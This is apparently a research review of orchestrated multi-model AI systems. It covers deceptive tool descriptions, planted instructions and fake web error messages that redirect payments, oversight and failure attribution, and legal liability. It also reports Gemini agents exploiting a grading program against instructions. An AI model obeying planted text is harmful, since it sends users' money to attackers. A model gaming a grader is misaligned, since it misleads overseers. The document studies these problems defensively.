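An agent using these descriptions completed 87.7% of 208 tasks, compared with 84.1% using the originals. When Ye and colleagues offered a tool alongside a degraded copy, the agent chose the copy 14.5% of the time if the copy lacked two main functions, but 41.6% of the time if it lacked only security checks. The new descriptions therefore revealed missing features much better than missing protections. Attackers could also put misleading names in the code itself, with success rates ranging from 44.7% to 67.4% over 15 rounds of attempts.

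TRUSTDESC's main limit is that it needs a tool's source code. Ye and colleagues dropped eight of their 20 sampled servers because they were remote or required paid accounts. Most commercial worker models would be excluded for the same reasons. ToolOrchestra's method of describing workers from their results on ten tasks needs no code, but ten tasks are unlikely to reveal a rare failure or a hidden side effect.

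**Trials in a sandbox**, an isolated environment with dummy data, could reveal some of those side effects. For example, a harness could record whether a supposedly local PDF converter tried to contact an outside server. Many tools could go through such a trial within hours of release. Trials would work less well for a payment service with no test version, and a malicious tool could run harmlessly until the trial ended.

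**Separating data from instructions** would let an orchestrator learn about a tool from its description without obeying everything in it. This is difficult because honest descriptions also contain instructions, such as to verify a user's identity with another tool first. *Think Twice Before You Act* (2026) proposes isolating a suspicious influence on the plan instead of removing every tool whose description mentions another tool. This keeps new tools available immediately, but it does not protect against a tool's false claims about itself.

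Faghih and colleagues recommend giving models a record of how each tool has behaved in past use. That would help with both errors and advertising in tool descriptions, but a new tool has no such record.

Many tools could join the pool on the day of release if they were scanned, tried in a sandbox and given descriptions based on the results. The harness could then limit them to tasks without private data or permanent effects until they had a longer record. This would reduce generality mainly by restricting tools that send messages, move money or change files, because their main purpose is to have permanent effects.

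### A joint test of transfer and resistance

No published study seems to have tested both transfer to new tools and resistance to false descriptions in the same orchestrator. Su and colleagues tested Orchestrator-8B with new workers and, separately, with malicious instructions, but those instructions were in the tasks, and the workers' descriptions were honest. *ToolOmni* (2026) tested a trained agent on unseen tools and then added up to 15 distracting ones. These were wrong for the task, but their descriptions weren't false.

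Researchers could start with the two versions of the model in *AdaReasoner*, one trained with ordinary tool definitions and one with randomised definitions. The second coped far better with rewritten definitions, and researchers could test whether it is also easier to deceive. They would give both models the same new tool with a description that is accurate, exaggerated, accurate but with added praise, or accurate but with a harmless planted instruction. The pool should also contain a reliable alternative, so that a bad choice of tool makes the result worse.

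The accurate description would measure transfer. Added praise would show how far advertising shifts the model's choices, and the planted instruction would show how often the model follows text unrelated to the user's task.

For the exaggerated description, the important measure is how quickly the model reduces its use of the tool after bad results. Suppose a model sends 80% of suitable steps to a tool whose description is accurate. It should start at about 80% for a tool that falsely makes the same claims, because the descriptions give it no way to tell the two apart. If the share fell to 20% after three bad results, the model would be learning from experience, whereas if it were still 70%, the model would be relying on the description despite the evidence. A model that used the tool only 10% of the time from the start would be harder to deceive, but it would also have failed to transfer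 to unseen tools.

If the model trained with randomised definitions transferred better but also obeyed more planted instructions, the two goals would conflict, and developers would have to rely on the harness for protection. If it transferred better without obeying more of them, that would show that a model can learn from descriptions without being controlled by them. The evidence so far is mixed. Wang and colleagues found that more capable models were often easier to mislead, while the newest Claude models in Shaikh and Montaruli's study resisted nearly every attack. Neither study included a small model trained as an orchestrator.

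## Whether a composed system is easier or harder to oversee than one model

Scanners, sandboxes and restricted permissions all need someone to set them up and notice when they fail. That overseer, usually the company running the system, has to see what the system is doing, stop harmful actions in time and find the cause when something goes wrong. A single model does much of its work internally, but an orchestrator has to pass work between components as text, which a harness can record or block. Some researchers see this as a clear advantage, while sceptics reply that the messages leave out a lot and that there can be far too many to read.

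A composed system gives an overseer more places to intervene, but researchers have rarely compared it with a single model doing the same work. They have studied only one part of oversight in detail, tracing a failure to its cause, and have found it difficult.

### Who expects oversight to be easier

*Small Language Models are the Future of Agentic AI* (2025), a position paper from NVIDIA, argues for building agents from small specialised models. It describes such systems as cheaper, easier to deploy and "faster to debug". Retraining a small model takes a few GPU-hours, so a developer could fix a fault overnight instead of over several weeks. The paper also recommends logging every call an agent makes to a model or tool, including the prompt and the reply, but the purpose is to collect training data for cheaper models. The paper's case is mainly about cost, and it gives no measurements to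 support the claim about debugging.

A more ambitious version of the argument is that overseers shouldn't need to know what models are thinking. *Institutional AI* (2026) proposes governing agents through public rules. A manifest lists what is forbidden, detectors look for violations, controllers impose penalties, and a log that nobody can rewrite records each event. The paper says that a model's internal signs of good intentions are too easy to fake. In *Agentic AI and the next intelligence explosion*, Evans, Bratton and Agüera y Arcas (2026) similarly favour "institutional alignment", which builds oversight into the institutions where agents work.

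The main test so far of *Institutional AI*'s approach used simulated markets to see whether companies run by language models would collude. Overseeing an orchestrator is quite different, because a rule against price-fixing is fairly easy to state in advance, while the harmful subtasks and pairs of skills described earlier often broke no rule individually.

Two of the same researchers also co-wrote an essay for Google DeepMind's in-house institute, *Artificial symbiotic intelligence* (Bratton, Agüera y Arcas and Manyika, 2026), which suggests that artificial general intelligence may arrive as a society of agents rather than as one model. According to Neely (2026), in *Agent networks*, the essay locates the society's collective intelligence in "the embedded rules, procedures, precedents, and feedback mechanisms of the scaffold". If that is right, people could read much of what determines the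 system's behaviour, because the scaffold is largely ordinary software and text. But Neely also reports that the essay describes an agent as a temporary assembly of models, memories and tools that keeps re-forming. An auditor might therefore approve an arrangement that no longer exists the next day.

### What the messages contain

An orchestrator must give each worker enough instruction to act on, so a log of its messages shows how it divided the task and what the workers returned. In a survey, Zhang proposes treating this record as the basic unit of audit. The record, called an *orchestration trace*, is a graph of events such as starting a subagent, delegating, calling a tool, returning a result and stopping. Zhang has published a standard format for these traces, with an example and a program that checks whether a trace is valid, so that researchers can replay and compare them.

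But an instruction shows what the orchestrator wanted done, not necessarily why, and a worker's reply may omit most of how it reached its answer. Many companies that sell access to reasoning models return only a summary of the reasoning, or none. This matters because the written reasoning can reveal problems that don't show in the answer. Shah and Dragan, in an essay for the DeepMind Institute, say people can use it to watch for scheming and deception.

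Hidden reasoning is also a problem for a company that uses one commercial model, so a composed system should be compared with the model the company would otherwise use. With an open orchestrator and several closed workers, the company can see the orchestrator's reasoning but not the workers', which is more than it could see with one closed model and less than with one open model.

The amount of text also makes oversight harder. A person who spent one minute on each of the 4,000 steps that Moonshot reports for Kimi K2.6 would need about 67 hours to read a single run. In practice another model would have to do most of the reading, and the overseer would depend on how well that model finds mistakes in long logs.

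### A small model in charge

One small controller is a convenient place to record and limit what a system does. If every call goes through it, a harness can set a budget, cap the number of calls or require approval for a payment. The harness can do the same for a single large model, which also has to make its tool calls through the harness.

A more distinctive advantage is that researchers can look inside a small controller whose weights are available. Ghosh and colleagues did this by calculating how much a tiny change in one worker's output would alter the orchestrator's choice:

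I(Eᵢ) = ‖∇hᵢ log P(Eᵢ | x)‖.

Here P(Eᵢ | x) is the probability of choosing worker Eᵢ for the prompt x, and hᵢ is the list of numbers representing that worker's output. A large value means the choice is sensitive to the worker's output. A value near zero suggests that the orchestrator would have called the worker regardless of its output.

They also altered the prompts to see what affected the orchestrator's choices. Removing the numbers had the most effect on arithmetic problems, while shuffling the sentences had more effect on programming and general knowledge questions. Those are sensible things for a policy to depend on. A policy that depended mainly on a worker's name would be more worrying, and the same kind of test could detect it.

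It is unclear how far the method extends to systems like ToolOrchestra. Ghosh and colleagues' orchestrator is a purpose-built router that reads the first 30 tokens of each worker's output and selects workers in sequence, but doesn't write instructions. Their measure captures only the effect of small changes, not the full causes of a decision. Applying the method to an eight-billion-parameter model that reasons at length would be much harder, though nobody outside OpenAI could even try it on GPT-5.

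A small controller may, however, be a poor supervisor. Even researchers who favour small models tend not to give them this job. *Small Language Models for Agentic Systems* (2025), a survey, recommends small models for most of an agent's work but reserves "safety-critical judgment" for large ones. NVIDIA's position paper suggests having a large model direct small ones, the reverse of ToolOrchestra's design. The paper also describes using ordinary code to direct all the models. Such a controller would be the easiest to inspect, since a person can read its rules, but it can't plan for situations its programmer did not anticipate.

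A developer could let a small orchestrator plan and have a stronger model approve risky actions, which would add cost only when such an action came up. The system would keep the advantage of a single point of control, but the stronger model would exercise judgement in place of the small one.

### Giving each worker only the permissions it needs

*Least privilege* is an old principle in computer security. Each component of a system gets only the permissions its job requires, which limits the damage it can do if it fails or an attacker takes it over.

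Suppose an assistant has to read a customer's emails, search the web and pay invoices. A single agent with all three permissions could read a malicious web page and follow its instructions to make a payment. A composed system can give web search and payments to separate workers, so that no worker can both open a web page and pay someone. The Conductor's access lists could help enforce this separation, although Sakana AI designed them to improve answers, not to protect data.

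Separate permissions limit what a worker can do directly, but its reports can still lead the orchestrator to take actions the worker can't. For example, if the web worker reports that an invoice is overdue and gives an attacker's account number, the orchestrator may have the payment worker send the money, even though both workers stay within their permissions. The fake error messages that Triedman and colleagues planted on web pages succeeded in roughly this way.

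Permissions work better when the harness also restricts what can pass between workers. In the invoice example, it could allow payments only to accounts the customer had already approved. That rule would stop the theft even if every model had been fooled. It would also block payment to a genuine new supplier until a person intervened.

The TrustFork experiments give some indirect support for tighter permissions, because workers did damage there that read-only access might have prevented.

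A developer can also apply least privilege to one model by running it in separate sessions, one with web access and another with payment access. The benefit therefore comes from separating the permissions and doesn't require different models. Separating them takes less redesign in an orchestrated system because the work is already divided.

### How errors add up

A common argument against long chains of delegation is that small error rates multiply. If each of ten steps succeeds 95% of the time, every step has to succeed, and failures are independent, the whole chain succeeds in

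0.95¹⁰ ≈ 0.60

of cases. Checking helps a great deal. If a checker catches four errors in five and the system then corrects them, the error rate for each step falls from 5% to 1%, and the chain succeeds in 0.99¹⁰, or about 90%, of cases. This ignores false alarms, which take time and may replace a correct result with a wrong one.

Longer chains need much more reliable components. To finish 4,000 necessary steps without a mistake 90% of the time, a system can make only one uncorrected error in about 38,000 steps on average. Real systems can tolerate more errors because many steps are optional or run in parallel as alternatives, and later steps can repair earlier ones.

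A single model that takes ten steps faces the same multiplication, so this arithmetic is not really an argument against composed systems. Delegation reduces reliability if it adds steps or loses information, and improves it if it brings in workers or checkers that make fewer mistakes. The calculation also depends heavily on the assumption that errors are independent.

A checker that shares a worker's misconceptions will approve some of its mistakes every time. Let e be the worker's error rate, c the share of ordinary errors that the checker catches, and s the share of errors that both models would make, none of which the checker catches. The error rate after checking is then

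e · [s + (1 − s)(1 − c)].

The table uses the same figures as before, with e at 5% and c at 80%.

| Errors shared with the checker | Error rate per step after checking | Success over ten steps |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1% | 90% |
| A quarter | 2% | 82% |
| Half | 3% | 74% |
| All | 5% | 60% |

If half of the errors are shared, the check loses more than half of its benefit. A developer might not notice this loss, because a checker tested on another model's mistakes could still catch 80% of them. Workers from different developers should share fewer errors than copies of one model, but their errors aren't guaranteed to be independent because they may have learned from similar data.

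Dependence between the steps of a chain, by contrast, can make the system more reliable than the average error rate suggests. Suppose each step has a 5% error rate because every step fails on the same one task in twenty and succeeds on the rest. A ten-step chain then succeeds on 95% of tasks, rather than the 60% expected if errors were independent. Real errors probably cluster to some extent, because some tasks are harder than others, so multiplying the average rates may underestimate how often a chain succeeds. It may also overestimate how well checking works, for the reason above. To predict a system's reliability, a developer would need to measure both kinds of dependence.

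Errors can also spread through the messages between agents. *DeepMind's agents cheated. Then other agents told on them* (Constantin, 2026) describes an experiment in which Google DeepMind gave 71 mathematical conjectures to 100 Gemini agents and told them not to cheat. One agent found a way to exploit the program that graded the answers, and the trick spread in 27 minutes. 14% of the agents cheated, and about a quarter reported it.

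This result partly supports both sides. Communication spread the exploit much faster than a hundred isolated agents would probably have found it. But it also let other agents discover and report the problem, and even agents from the same model family didn't all behave alike. Since all of them were Gemini agents, the experiment can't show whether a mixed group would have resisted better.

### Tracing a failure to its cause

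If composed systems really are faster to debug, an overseer should be able to read the log of a failed attempt and find the component that caused the failure. Zhang, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Which Agent Causes Task Failures and When?*, made this *failure attribution* task measurable. They define a *decisive error* as a mistake whose correction would have turned failure into success. Formally, let Z(τ) be 1 if trajectory τ fails and 0 if it succeeds. An action by agent i at step t is a decisive error if

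Z(τ) = 1 and Z(τ⁽ⁱ,ᵗ⁾) = 0,

where τ⁽ⁱ,ᵗ⁾ is the trajectory with that action corrected, everything before it unchanged and everything after it adjusted to follow correctly. If there are several decisive errors, the earliest counts as the cause.

In the earlier example about Sputnik, suppose the search worker gave 24 July 1969, when the astronauts returned to Earth, instead of 20 July, when they landed. The coding worker would correctly count the days between the dates it received and return 4,311 instead of 4,307. Correcting the search result would correct the answer, so the search worker made the decisive error. If the orchestrator had also misspelled "Sputnik" but still got the right launch date, the misspelling would be a mistake but not a decisive one.

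Zhang and colleagues built the Who&When benchmark from 184 failed attempts at research questions. Most came from teams of GPT-4o agents that another program had assembled for each question, with logs of at most ten steps. The rest came from Magentic-One, a general-purpose system with five specialised agents and logs of up to 130 steps. Three experts labelled the agent and step responsible for each failure, which took them 84 hours in total, or about 27 minutes each. They were unsure about 15% to 30% of their first judgements and resolved these by discussion.

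The researchers then had GPT-4o do the same job in three ways. It read the whole log at once, read one step at a time until it found a mistake, or repeatedly chose which half of the log contained the mistake. The table shows the percentage of correct identifications when GPT-4o didn't know the right answer to the original question, as an overseer usually doesn't.

| Method | Assembled teams: agent | Assembled teams: step | Magentic-One: agent | Magentic-One: step |
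|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random guess | 29.1 | 19.1 | 12.0 | 4.2 |
| Whole log at once | 51.1 | 13.5 | 53.4 | 3.5 |
| One step at a time | 26.0 | 15.3 | 32.8 | 8.8 |
| Repeated halving | 30.1 | 16.6 | 36.2 | 6.9 |

On the assembled teams, all three methods were worse than random guessing at finding the step. The paper's headline results, 53.5% for finding the agent and 14.2% for finding the step, are averages over both kinds of system, with and without the right answer. No single method achieved both figures, because reading the whole log was best for the agent and reading one step at a time was best for the step.

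Performance also got worse as the logs got longer. On Magentic-One logs of 93 to 130 steps, all three methods found almost none of the decisive errors. Results improved somewhat when GPT-4o first named the agent at fault from the whole log and then checked only that agent's actions. This combination found the right step in 12.3% of Magentic-One's failures, but it used almost nine times as many tokens as reading the log once.

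Approximate answers may still be useful. When a guess within five steps counted as correct, reading the whole log succeeded 43.1% of the time. That could save a person a lot of reading in a log of 100 steps, but almost none in a log of ten.

The methods were also better at finding patterns over many failures. All three correctly identified Magentic-One's web-browsing agent as the one responsible for the most decisive errors. This is fairly good evidence that a developer can find and replace a faulty part if it fails often. But an overseer investigating one serious incident needs to know what happened in that case, and the methods did poorly on single failures.

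### Later results and the dispute over single causes

GPT-4o is now an old model, and later methods do better. *StepFinder* (Zhu, 2026) uses a lightweight program, instead of a language model, to read the log and give each step an error score. It found more decisive steps on Who&When than methods based on language models did, and took 79% less time than the fastest of them. AgenTracer, according to *Neglected Free Lunch from Post-training* (2026), is a version of Qwen3-8B trained with GRPO on 2,500 labelled failures. Orchestrator-8B is also built on Qwen3-8B. An orchestrator and its investigator could therefore share a base model, which might lead them to overlook the same mistakes.

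In October 2026, *Error-Propagation Modeling for Failure Attribution in LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems* reported that its method, EMFA, had the best step accuracy of the methods compared on both parts of Who&When. EMFA follows how an error passes from one agent to the next. Its step accuracy stayed fairly high on longer logs, which suggests that the collapse on long logs was partly a weakness of the earlier methods. But every method still identified the responsible agent much more accurately than the step. EMFA also became worse at identifying the agent on some longer logs, possibly because it looks for certain patterns of failure and misses others.

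Identifying the agent responsible for a failure is easier than identifying the step, partly because one agent may act many times in a log. As *A Mechanistic Study of Automated Failure Attribution in LLM-based Agentic Systems* (2026) points out, a guess can therefore name the right agent but the wrong step. Knowing the agent is enough for a developer to decide which one to replace, but correcting an instruction or a permission usually requires knowing the step.

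The labels may cause part of the difficulty. Suppose a checking worker had approved the wrong date for the Moon landing. Correcting that approval would also have made the answer correct, but the rule about the earliest error attributes the failure only to the search worker. An overseer might well prefer to fix the checker, because a better checker would catch other mistakes too.

*Rethinking Failure Attribution in Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) makes this objection more generally. It argues that a failure can have several reasonable explanations, and scores models on how well they rank the possible causes. Under that scoring, language models did well when the researchers sampled several answers from each, and the models' explanations agreed well with those of human experts. The paper concludes that models looked close to random on earlier benchmarks because those benchmarks accepted only one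 answer.

That is probably part of the explanation, but ranking several causes is also an easier task. An engineer can test each of five plausible causes, but the same list may be much less helpful to someone who has to establish what caused a particular loss. The new scoring also can't explain why accuracy fell on longer logs, since every log had the same kind of label.

A newer benchmark, Who&When Pro, avoids much of the guesswork by creating failures with known causes. According to *ReCast* (2026), the benchmark's developers took successful attempts, inserted one error into each and kept only those that then failed. This produced 12,326 failed trajectories from 15 agent frameworks, with 18 types of error. The labels are more reliable because each inserted error turned a success into a failure. However, an artificial error in an otherwise sound attempt may be easier to find than a real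 one, which often occurs alongside other mistakes. *DeFA* (2026) notes that some trajectories in the benchmark still have more than one acceptable answer.

All of these benchmarks start from an attempt already known to have failed, so they don't measure whether an overseer would notice the failure. A system may leak a password and still give the correct final answer, in which case nobody would have a reason to examine the log.

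### Replacing parts and testing combinations

A developer can replace a faulty worker without retraining the others, whereas correcting one fault in a large model may affect its other abilities. But the orchestrator's policy may depend on the old worker, as the transfer experiments showed, so the developer still has to test the whole system after replacing it.

Workers can also change without the developer doing anything, because a company that hosts a model may update it while keeping the same name. This can happen with a single hosted model too, but it happens more often in a pool. If each of the thirteen workers in ToolOrchestra's full catalogue changed once every six months, something in the pool would change about every two weeks. Fixed model versions would help where companies offer them, at least until the companies withdraw them.

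Workers can be combined in far more ways than there are workers. Thirteen workers can form 8,191 pools, and 4,096 of them contain any given worker. A change to one worker could therefore affect about half of the pools a developer had tested. A single pool of thirteen workers can be assigned to five consecutive steps in 371,293 ways.

Nobody needs to test all of these. Testing only the 78 pairs of workers could detect problems like the one Jones and colleagues found when combining a strong model with one that complies with harmful requests. It would miss problems that depend on three workers or a particular order. A developer can also reduce the number of combinations by using a small, fixed pool, but this gives up much of the flexibility that makes orchestration attractive.

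### What researchers have tested

Research on failure attribution has partly tested the benefits of readable messages and replaceable parts. Automated methods can identify an agent that often causes failures, but they are less reliable at explaining a single failure. Researchers have also managed to examine the internals of a small router. The case for least privilege rests mostly on general experience in computer security and on failures that tighter permissions might have prevented.

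There is good evidence that long logs are hard to search and that a worker's report can mislead an orchestrator. The effects of unannounced model changes and of the growing number of combinations follow mostly from arithmetic. The attribution benchmarks don't show that composed systems are harder to oversee than single models, because a single agent's 100-step log might be just as hard to search.

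Who&When Pro would allow that comparison because it includes both kinds of system. Researchers could match single-agent and multi-agent failures by length and type of error, then compare how often the same method finds the right step. They should run the test once with all the reasoning visible and once with only the messages and tool calls. If composed systems had an advantage only when the workers' reasoning was visible, a pool of closed commercial models would not have it.

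A test of least privilege would need three versions of one system: a single agent with every permission, the same agent in separate sessions with different permissions, and an orchestrator with separate workers. All three would face the same planted attacks and ordinary tasks. If the two divided versions did equally well, the protection would come from dividing the permissions, not from using several models. If the orchestrator did worse than the separate sessions, its messages would be carrying attacks across the permission boundaries.

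## Who answers for a system built from several companies' models

After an overseer traces a failure to one component, someone must decide which company should answer for it. The company that built the product (the *deployer*), the orchestrator's maker, the providers of the worker models and the owner of a tool may all have contributed. The other companies' standard contracts assign most of the responsibility to the deployer, which may know less than any of them about what the models did. AI laws do little to correct this, because the duties they set for models mostly apply to each model separately.

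Sakana Fugu, which Sakana AI put on general sale in June 2026, shows how the problem arises. It sends requests to models from companies such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, but customers buy it as one model with one interface.

### What Sakana AI tells its customers

Sakana AI's *Sakana Fugu Technical Report* (2026) describes two versions. The basic one, Fugu, grew out of TRINITY and picks one worker for each input. Fugu Ultra grew out of the Conductor and plans workflows of up to five steps. At launch, the pool included GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.8 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. Fugu Ultra scored 73.7 on SWE-Bench Pro, a software engineering benchmark, compared with 69.2 for the best of those three. On Humanity's Last Exam, it roughly matched the best of them (50.0 against 49.8). The basic version scored 59.0 on SWE-Bench Pro, ten points below Claude Opus 4.8, so combining models doesn't always help.

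Sakana AI doesn't tell Fugu customers which models handled a request. On its product page, *Sakana Fugu multi-agent system as a model*, the company explains that this information is proprietary and "not exposed by design". It does report the tokens and cost of each request. The cost may have offered a clue, because the basic version's price has depended on the underlying models, but from January 2027 the rates will be the same whichever models are used.

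Customers can exclude models from the basic version's pool, for example to keep data away from one provider. The pools of Fugu Ultra and a cheaper version, Fugu Max, are fixed, although businesses can ask for a special arrangement. Customers who choose Fugu Ultra for their hardest work therefore have less control over which providers receive their data than they would with the basic version.

The pool also changes over time. Sakana AI expects to spend about two weeks training and evaluating updated versions after each new frontier model release, so it evidently doesn't rely on its orchestrators to use a new worker well from a description alone. *Sakana Fugu*, published on the code-sharing site GitHub, dates its results to June 2026 and says the company keeps updating the pool and retraining the orchestrators. A customer that tested Fugu in June may be using a different system by December.

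The boldest claim is in Sakana AI's launch announcement, *Sakana Fugu*, where the company promised frontier capability "without the risk of export controls". It pointed to recent controls on Anthropic's Fable and Mythos models and argued that Fugu could route around any provider that restricted access. This is true in the narrow sense that losing Fable 5 or Mythos Preview couldn't interrupt the service, since neither was in Fugu's pool of models.

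But Fugu still depends on the models in its pool, and several providers could restrict access at once, as The Decoder's *Sakana AI's Fugu orchestrates multiple LLMs to match Anthropic's Fable and Mythos* (2026) points out. GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.8 and Gemini 3.1 Pro all come from American companies, so a single change in US policy could affect all three. In September, Sakana AI's *Introducing Fugu Max and Fugu Ultra v2* (2026) described a larger pool of open and specialised models and claimed that the new Fugu Ultra didn't rely on individual proprietary frontier models. That would reduce the risk, though the announcement doesn't list the whole pool. Sakana AI's *API Platform Terms of Service* (2026) still require customers to comply with export controls themselves.

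The company has published much less about safety. The eleven benchmarks and several demonstrations in its technical report all test ability. The report has no results on whether Fugu refuses harmful requests, resists planted instructions, or splits a harmful task into parts that its worker models will accept.

Such results would be particularly useful for Fugu-Cyber, a version of Fugu for security work. Sakana AI's *Introducing Fugu-Cyber* reports a success rate of 86.9% on CyberGym, a test of analysing software vulnerabilities, and compares the system to Anthropic's Mythos Preview. The stated safeguards are a ban on offensive misuse and a manual review of each applicant. These may keep out many attackers, but they don't show what the system would do for an attacker who got in. The announcement reports no safety tests.

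Outsiders can't easily fill the gap. Sakana AI's *Usage Policy* (June 2026) forbids testing and security evaluation without the company's written approval. This may protect against attacks disguised as research, but it also lets the company decide who examines the service.

As of early December 2026, Fugu isn't available in the European Union or the rest of the European Economic Area. Sakana AI says this is because it is still working to comply with data protection law and other EU rules. Its terms also exclude the United Kingdom and Switzerland.

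### One loss and five parties

Suppose a photo company offers an assistant that tidies customers' albums. It runs on an orchestrator like Fugu Ultra and deletes files through another company's storage tool. A customer asks it to remove duplicates, and the orchestrator plans three steps. The first worker lists 600 likely duplicates. The second checks the list and warns that many are different pictures taken seconds apart. The third deletes the files without receiving the warning, because its access list includes only the first worker's result.

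According to the tool's description, customers can recover deleted files for 30 days, but the tool erases them immediately, and the customer loses 400 family photographs.

| Party | What it knew | What it could have done |
|---|---|---|
| Customer | Which pictures mattered | Kept another copy, or checked the list if the assistant had shown it |
| Photo company | That the assistant could delete irreplaceable files | Kept a backup, or required approval before deletion |
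| Orchestrator's maker | The plan, the warning and which workers received it, if it kept a log | Made the orchestrator pass every warning to a worker about to delete something |
| Third worker's provider | That its model had a request to delete a list of files | Trained the model to ask before deleting so many |
| Tool's owner | That deletion was permanent | Corrected the description |

Any of the last four could have prevented the loss, but none had all the relevant information. The photo company didn't know about the warning. The orchestrator's maker didn't know that the tool's description was false, and the third worker's provider had no sign that anyone had objected.

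The evidence about the warning would exist, at least for a while. Fugu Ultra has to record which worker made each tool call and where that worker sits in the workflow so that it can return the tool's reply to the right worker. But Sakana AI's terms don't require it to keep a customer's inputs and outputs, and they allow it to delete them without notice. The photo company could therefore be blamed for a decision it can't reconstruct. Even with a complete log, current failure attribution methods would identify the responsible agent more reliably than the mistaken step.

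### How the contracts divide the loss

If the orchestrator were Fugu, the photo company would bear nearly all of the loss. Under Sakana AI's terms, customers use the output at their own risk, and Sakana AI disclaims responsibility for output from other providers' services. It accepts liability for wilful misconduct and gross negligence. If a court still held it liable for ordinary negligence, the terms would cap damages at what the customer had paid in the previous six months, which is $120 for a business on the $20 monthly plan.

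The photo company would also have to reimburse Sakana AI if someone else sued over harm connected with the company's use of the service. The company might have broken the contract before anything went wrong, because the terms forbid customers from submitting personal information about themselves or others, which probably includes family photographs.

The providers of worker models use similar clauses. Anthropic's *Commercial terms* make the customer responsible for judging whether outputs suit its purpose, including whether a person should review them. AWS's *Serverless Third-Party Models on Amazon Bedrock* contains the same clause for people who buy access to Anthropic's models through Amazon. In the photo example, the orchestrator's maker is the worker provider's customer, and it passes the duty on to the photo company. Thinking Machines' *Service Terms of Use* disclaim liability for other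 companies' models beyond making them available.

The chain can include more companies. *Fugu blends models task by task* lists OpenRouter and Vercel among those that also sell access to Fugu. Large customers and suppliers may also negotiate terms that differ from the published contracts.

A clause like this is reasonable when a company buys one model and can test it for its own purpose. It is harder to defend when the buyer can't find out which model produced an output, can't choose the models in the pool and needs permission to run security tests. The photo company could still keep backups and require approval for deletions, but it could have learned only from the damage that the orchestrator sometimes leaves a warning out of a worker's instructions.

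### Where responsibility should fall

The case for holding the deployer responsible is that it chose to offer the service, knows what is at stake, and can limit the assistant's permissions. Ayres and Balkin (2024), in *The Law of AI Is the Law of Risky Agents Without Intentions*, argue that the law should judge the people and companies behind AI systems by objective standards of care, since the programs have no intentions for a court to examine. Under such standards, an injured customer wouldn't have to explain what went on inside any model. A deployer that pays for losses also has a reason to keep backups.

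In a system like Fugu, this argument applies to both the photo company, which assembled the product, and Sakana AI, which assembled the team of models. If only the photo company were responsible, Sakana AI would have little reason to fix how warnings pass between workers, especially with damages capped at six months' fees. Small deployers may also be unable to pay for a large loss.

Others would place more responsibility on model developers. Weil (2024), in *Tort Law as a Tool for Mitigating Catastrophic Risk from Artificial Intelligence*, argues for strict liability, under which a developer would pay for harm from advanced AI even if it had taken reasonable care. Developers can change how a model behaves everywhere, and they usually have more money than deployers. Strict liability also avoids a long argument over which precautions were reasonable.

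But a worker's developer may have had no way to recognise the harm. In the photo example, the third worker received a normal request to delete files that another worker had identified as duplicates. If its developer had to pay for every such loss, it might stop supplying models to orchestrators or make them refuse ordinary deletions. The argument for liability is stronger against Sakana AI, which trained the model that planned the workflow. It is also stronger against a worker's developer when the worker proceeds despite a danger evident from its input.

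The third approach is to divide responsibility in advance by contract. In *Intelligent AI Delegation*, a Google DeepMind proposal, Tomašev, Franklin and Osindero (2026) warn that long chains of delegation make it unclear who is to blame. They borrow the term "zone of indifference" from the study of organisations for the range of instructions that someone carries out without thinking critically. If every agent in a chain has a wide zone, a misunderstanding can pass through all of them. They propose that agents stop and question an ambiguous request, or ask a person to check it, even when it breaks no rule.

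Tomašev and colleagues propose that, before work starts, the parties agree on a contract that protects both sides and sets out what each must deliver, how it will be verified, who monitors progress and what happens after a breach. Irreversible tasks, such as permanently deleting photographs, would need stricter "liability firebreaks", which limit how far responsibility can pass down the chain.

They also propose "contract-first decomposition", in which an agent delegates a piece of work only if someone can verify the result precisely. If nobody can, the agent splits the work further. In the photo example, before deleting anything, a program could have confirmed that an identical copy of each file would remain. That check would have saved all 400 pictures, though it would have left many near-duplicates in the album.

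Splitting work into smaller pieces makes it easier to verify, but Ding and colleagues' orchestrator refused fewer dangerous tasks when it split them further. Google DeepMind's proposal is a framework, not an experiment, so it doesn't show which effect would matter more.

Another weakness of contracts is that the party that writes them can assign the risk to everyone else, as in Sakana AI's terms. An injured customer may have no contract with most of the companies involved. Kolt (2025), in *Governing AI Agents*, also doubts that the usual ways of controlling a human agent, such as incentives and monitoring, will work as well on AI agents that act very quickly and make decisions people can't interpret.

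The photo example suggests combining the first and third approaches. The customer should be able to claim from the photo company, because they dealt with that company. The photo company should then be able to recover a share from the tool's owner for the false description and from the orchestrator's maker for the lost warning. For this to work, the orchestrator's maker would have to keep a log and release it after a loss, and its contract couldn't cap its share at a trivial amount.

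The EU's revised Product Liability Directive (2024) comes fairly close to this. It treats software as a product and applies to products that reach the market after 9 December 2026. A person can claim for the destruction of data they don't use professionally, which would include family photographs. If several companies are liable for the same damage, the person can claim the full amount from any of them, and no contract can remove that right. The maker of a defective component can be liable too. Courts haven't yet had to decide whether an orchestrator's missing warning counts as a defect.

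### The EU AI Act and the compute threshold

The EU AI Act sets separate duties for AI systems and for the general-purpose models inside them. Its heaviest duties for systems apply to "high-risk" uses such as hiring and credit scoring, and the EU has postponed most of these duties from August 2026 to December 2027. The photo assistant probably isn't high-risk, so the Act would require little of the photo company.

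A company that used the same orchestrator to rank job applicants would have far more duties. It would need logs and human oversight, and the Act would require a written agreement with each supplier of an important component, giving the company the information and technical access it needs to comply. An orchestrator's maker could hardly meet that duty while refusing to reveal which models the orchestrator had used. A company also takes on the main legal duties if it puts its own name on a high-risk system, substantially modifies one, or puts an ordinary system to a high-risk use.

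Developers of general-purpose models must document them and give information to companies that build on them. Developers of models with "systemic risk" have further duties, including adversarial testing and reporting serious incidents. The Act presumes that a model has systemic risk if its training used more than 10²⁵ arithmetic operations, such as additions or multiplications.

A common estimate of the operations in training is

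C ≈ 6 · N · D,

where N is the number of parameters and D the number of tokens in the training data. The 6 stands for about two operations per parameter to process each token and four more to work out how to adjust the weights. Alibaba trained its Qwen3 models on about 36 trillion tokens. For Qwen3-8B, the base of ToolOrchestra's Orchestrator-8B, the estimate is

6 × (8 × 10⁹) × (3.6 × 10¹³) ≈ 1.7 × 10²⁴,

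or about a sixth of the threshold. Yet with GPT-5 among its workers, Orchestrator-8B scored higher than GPT-5 alone on Humanity's Last Exam. A system can therefore reach frontier performance under the direction of a model well below the line. Whether this is true of Fugu is unknown. An announcement from April 2026, Sakana AI's *Sakana Fugu*, describes the orchestrator as a small language model, but the company hasn't published its size.

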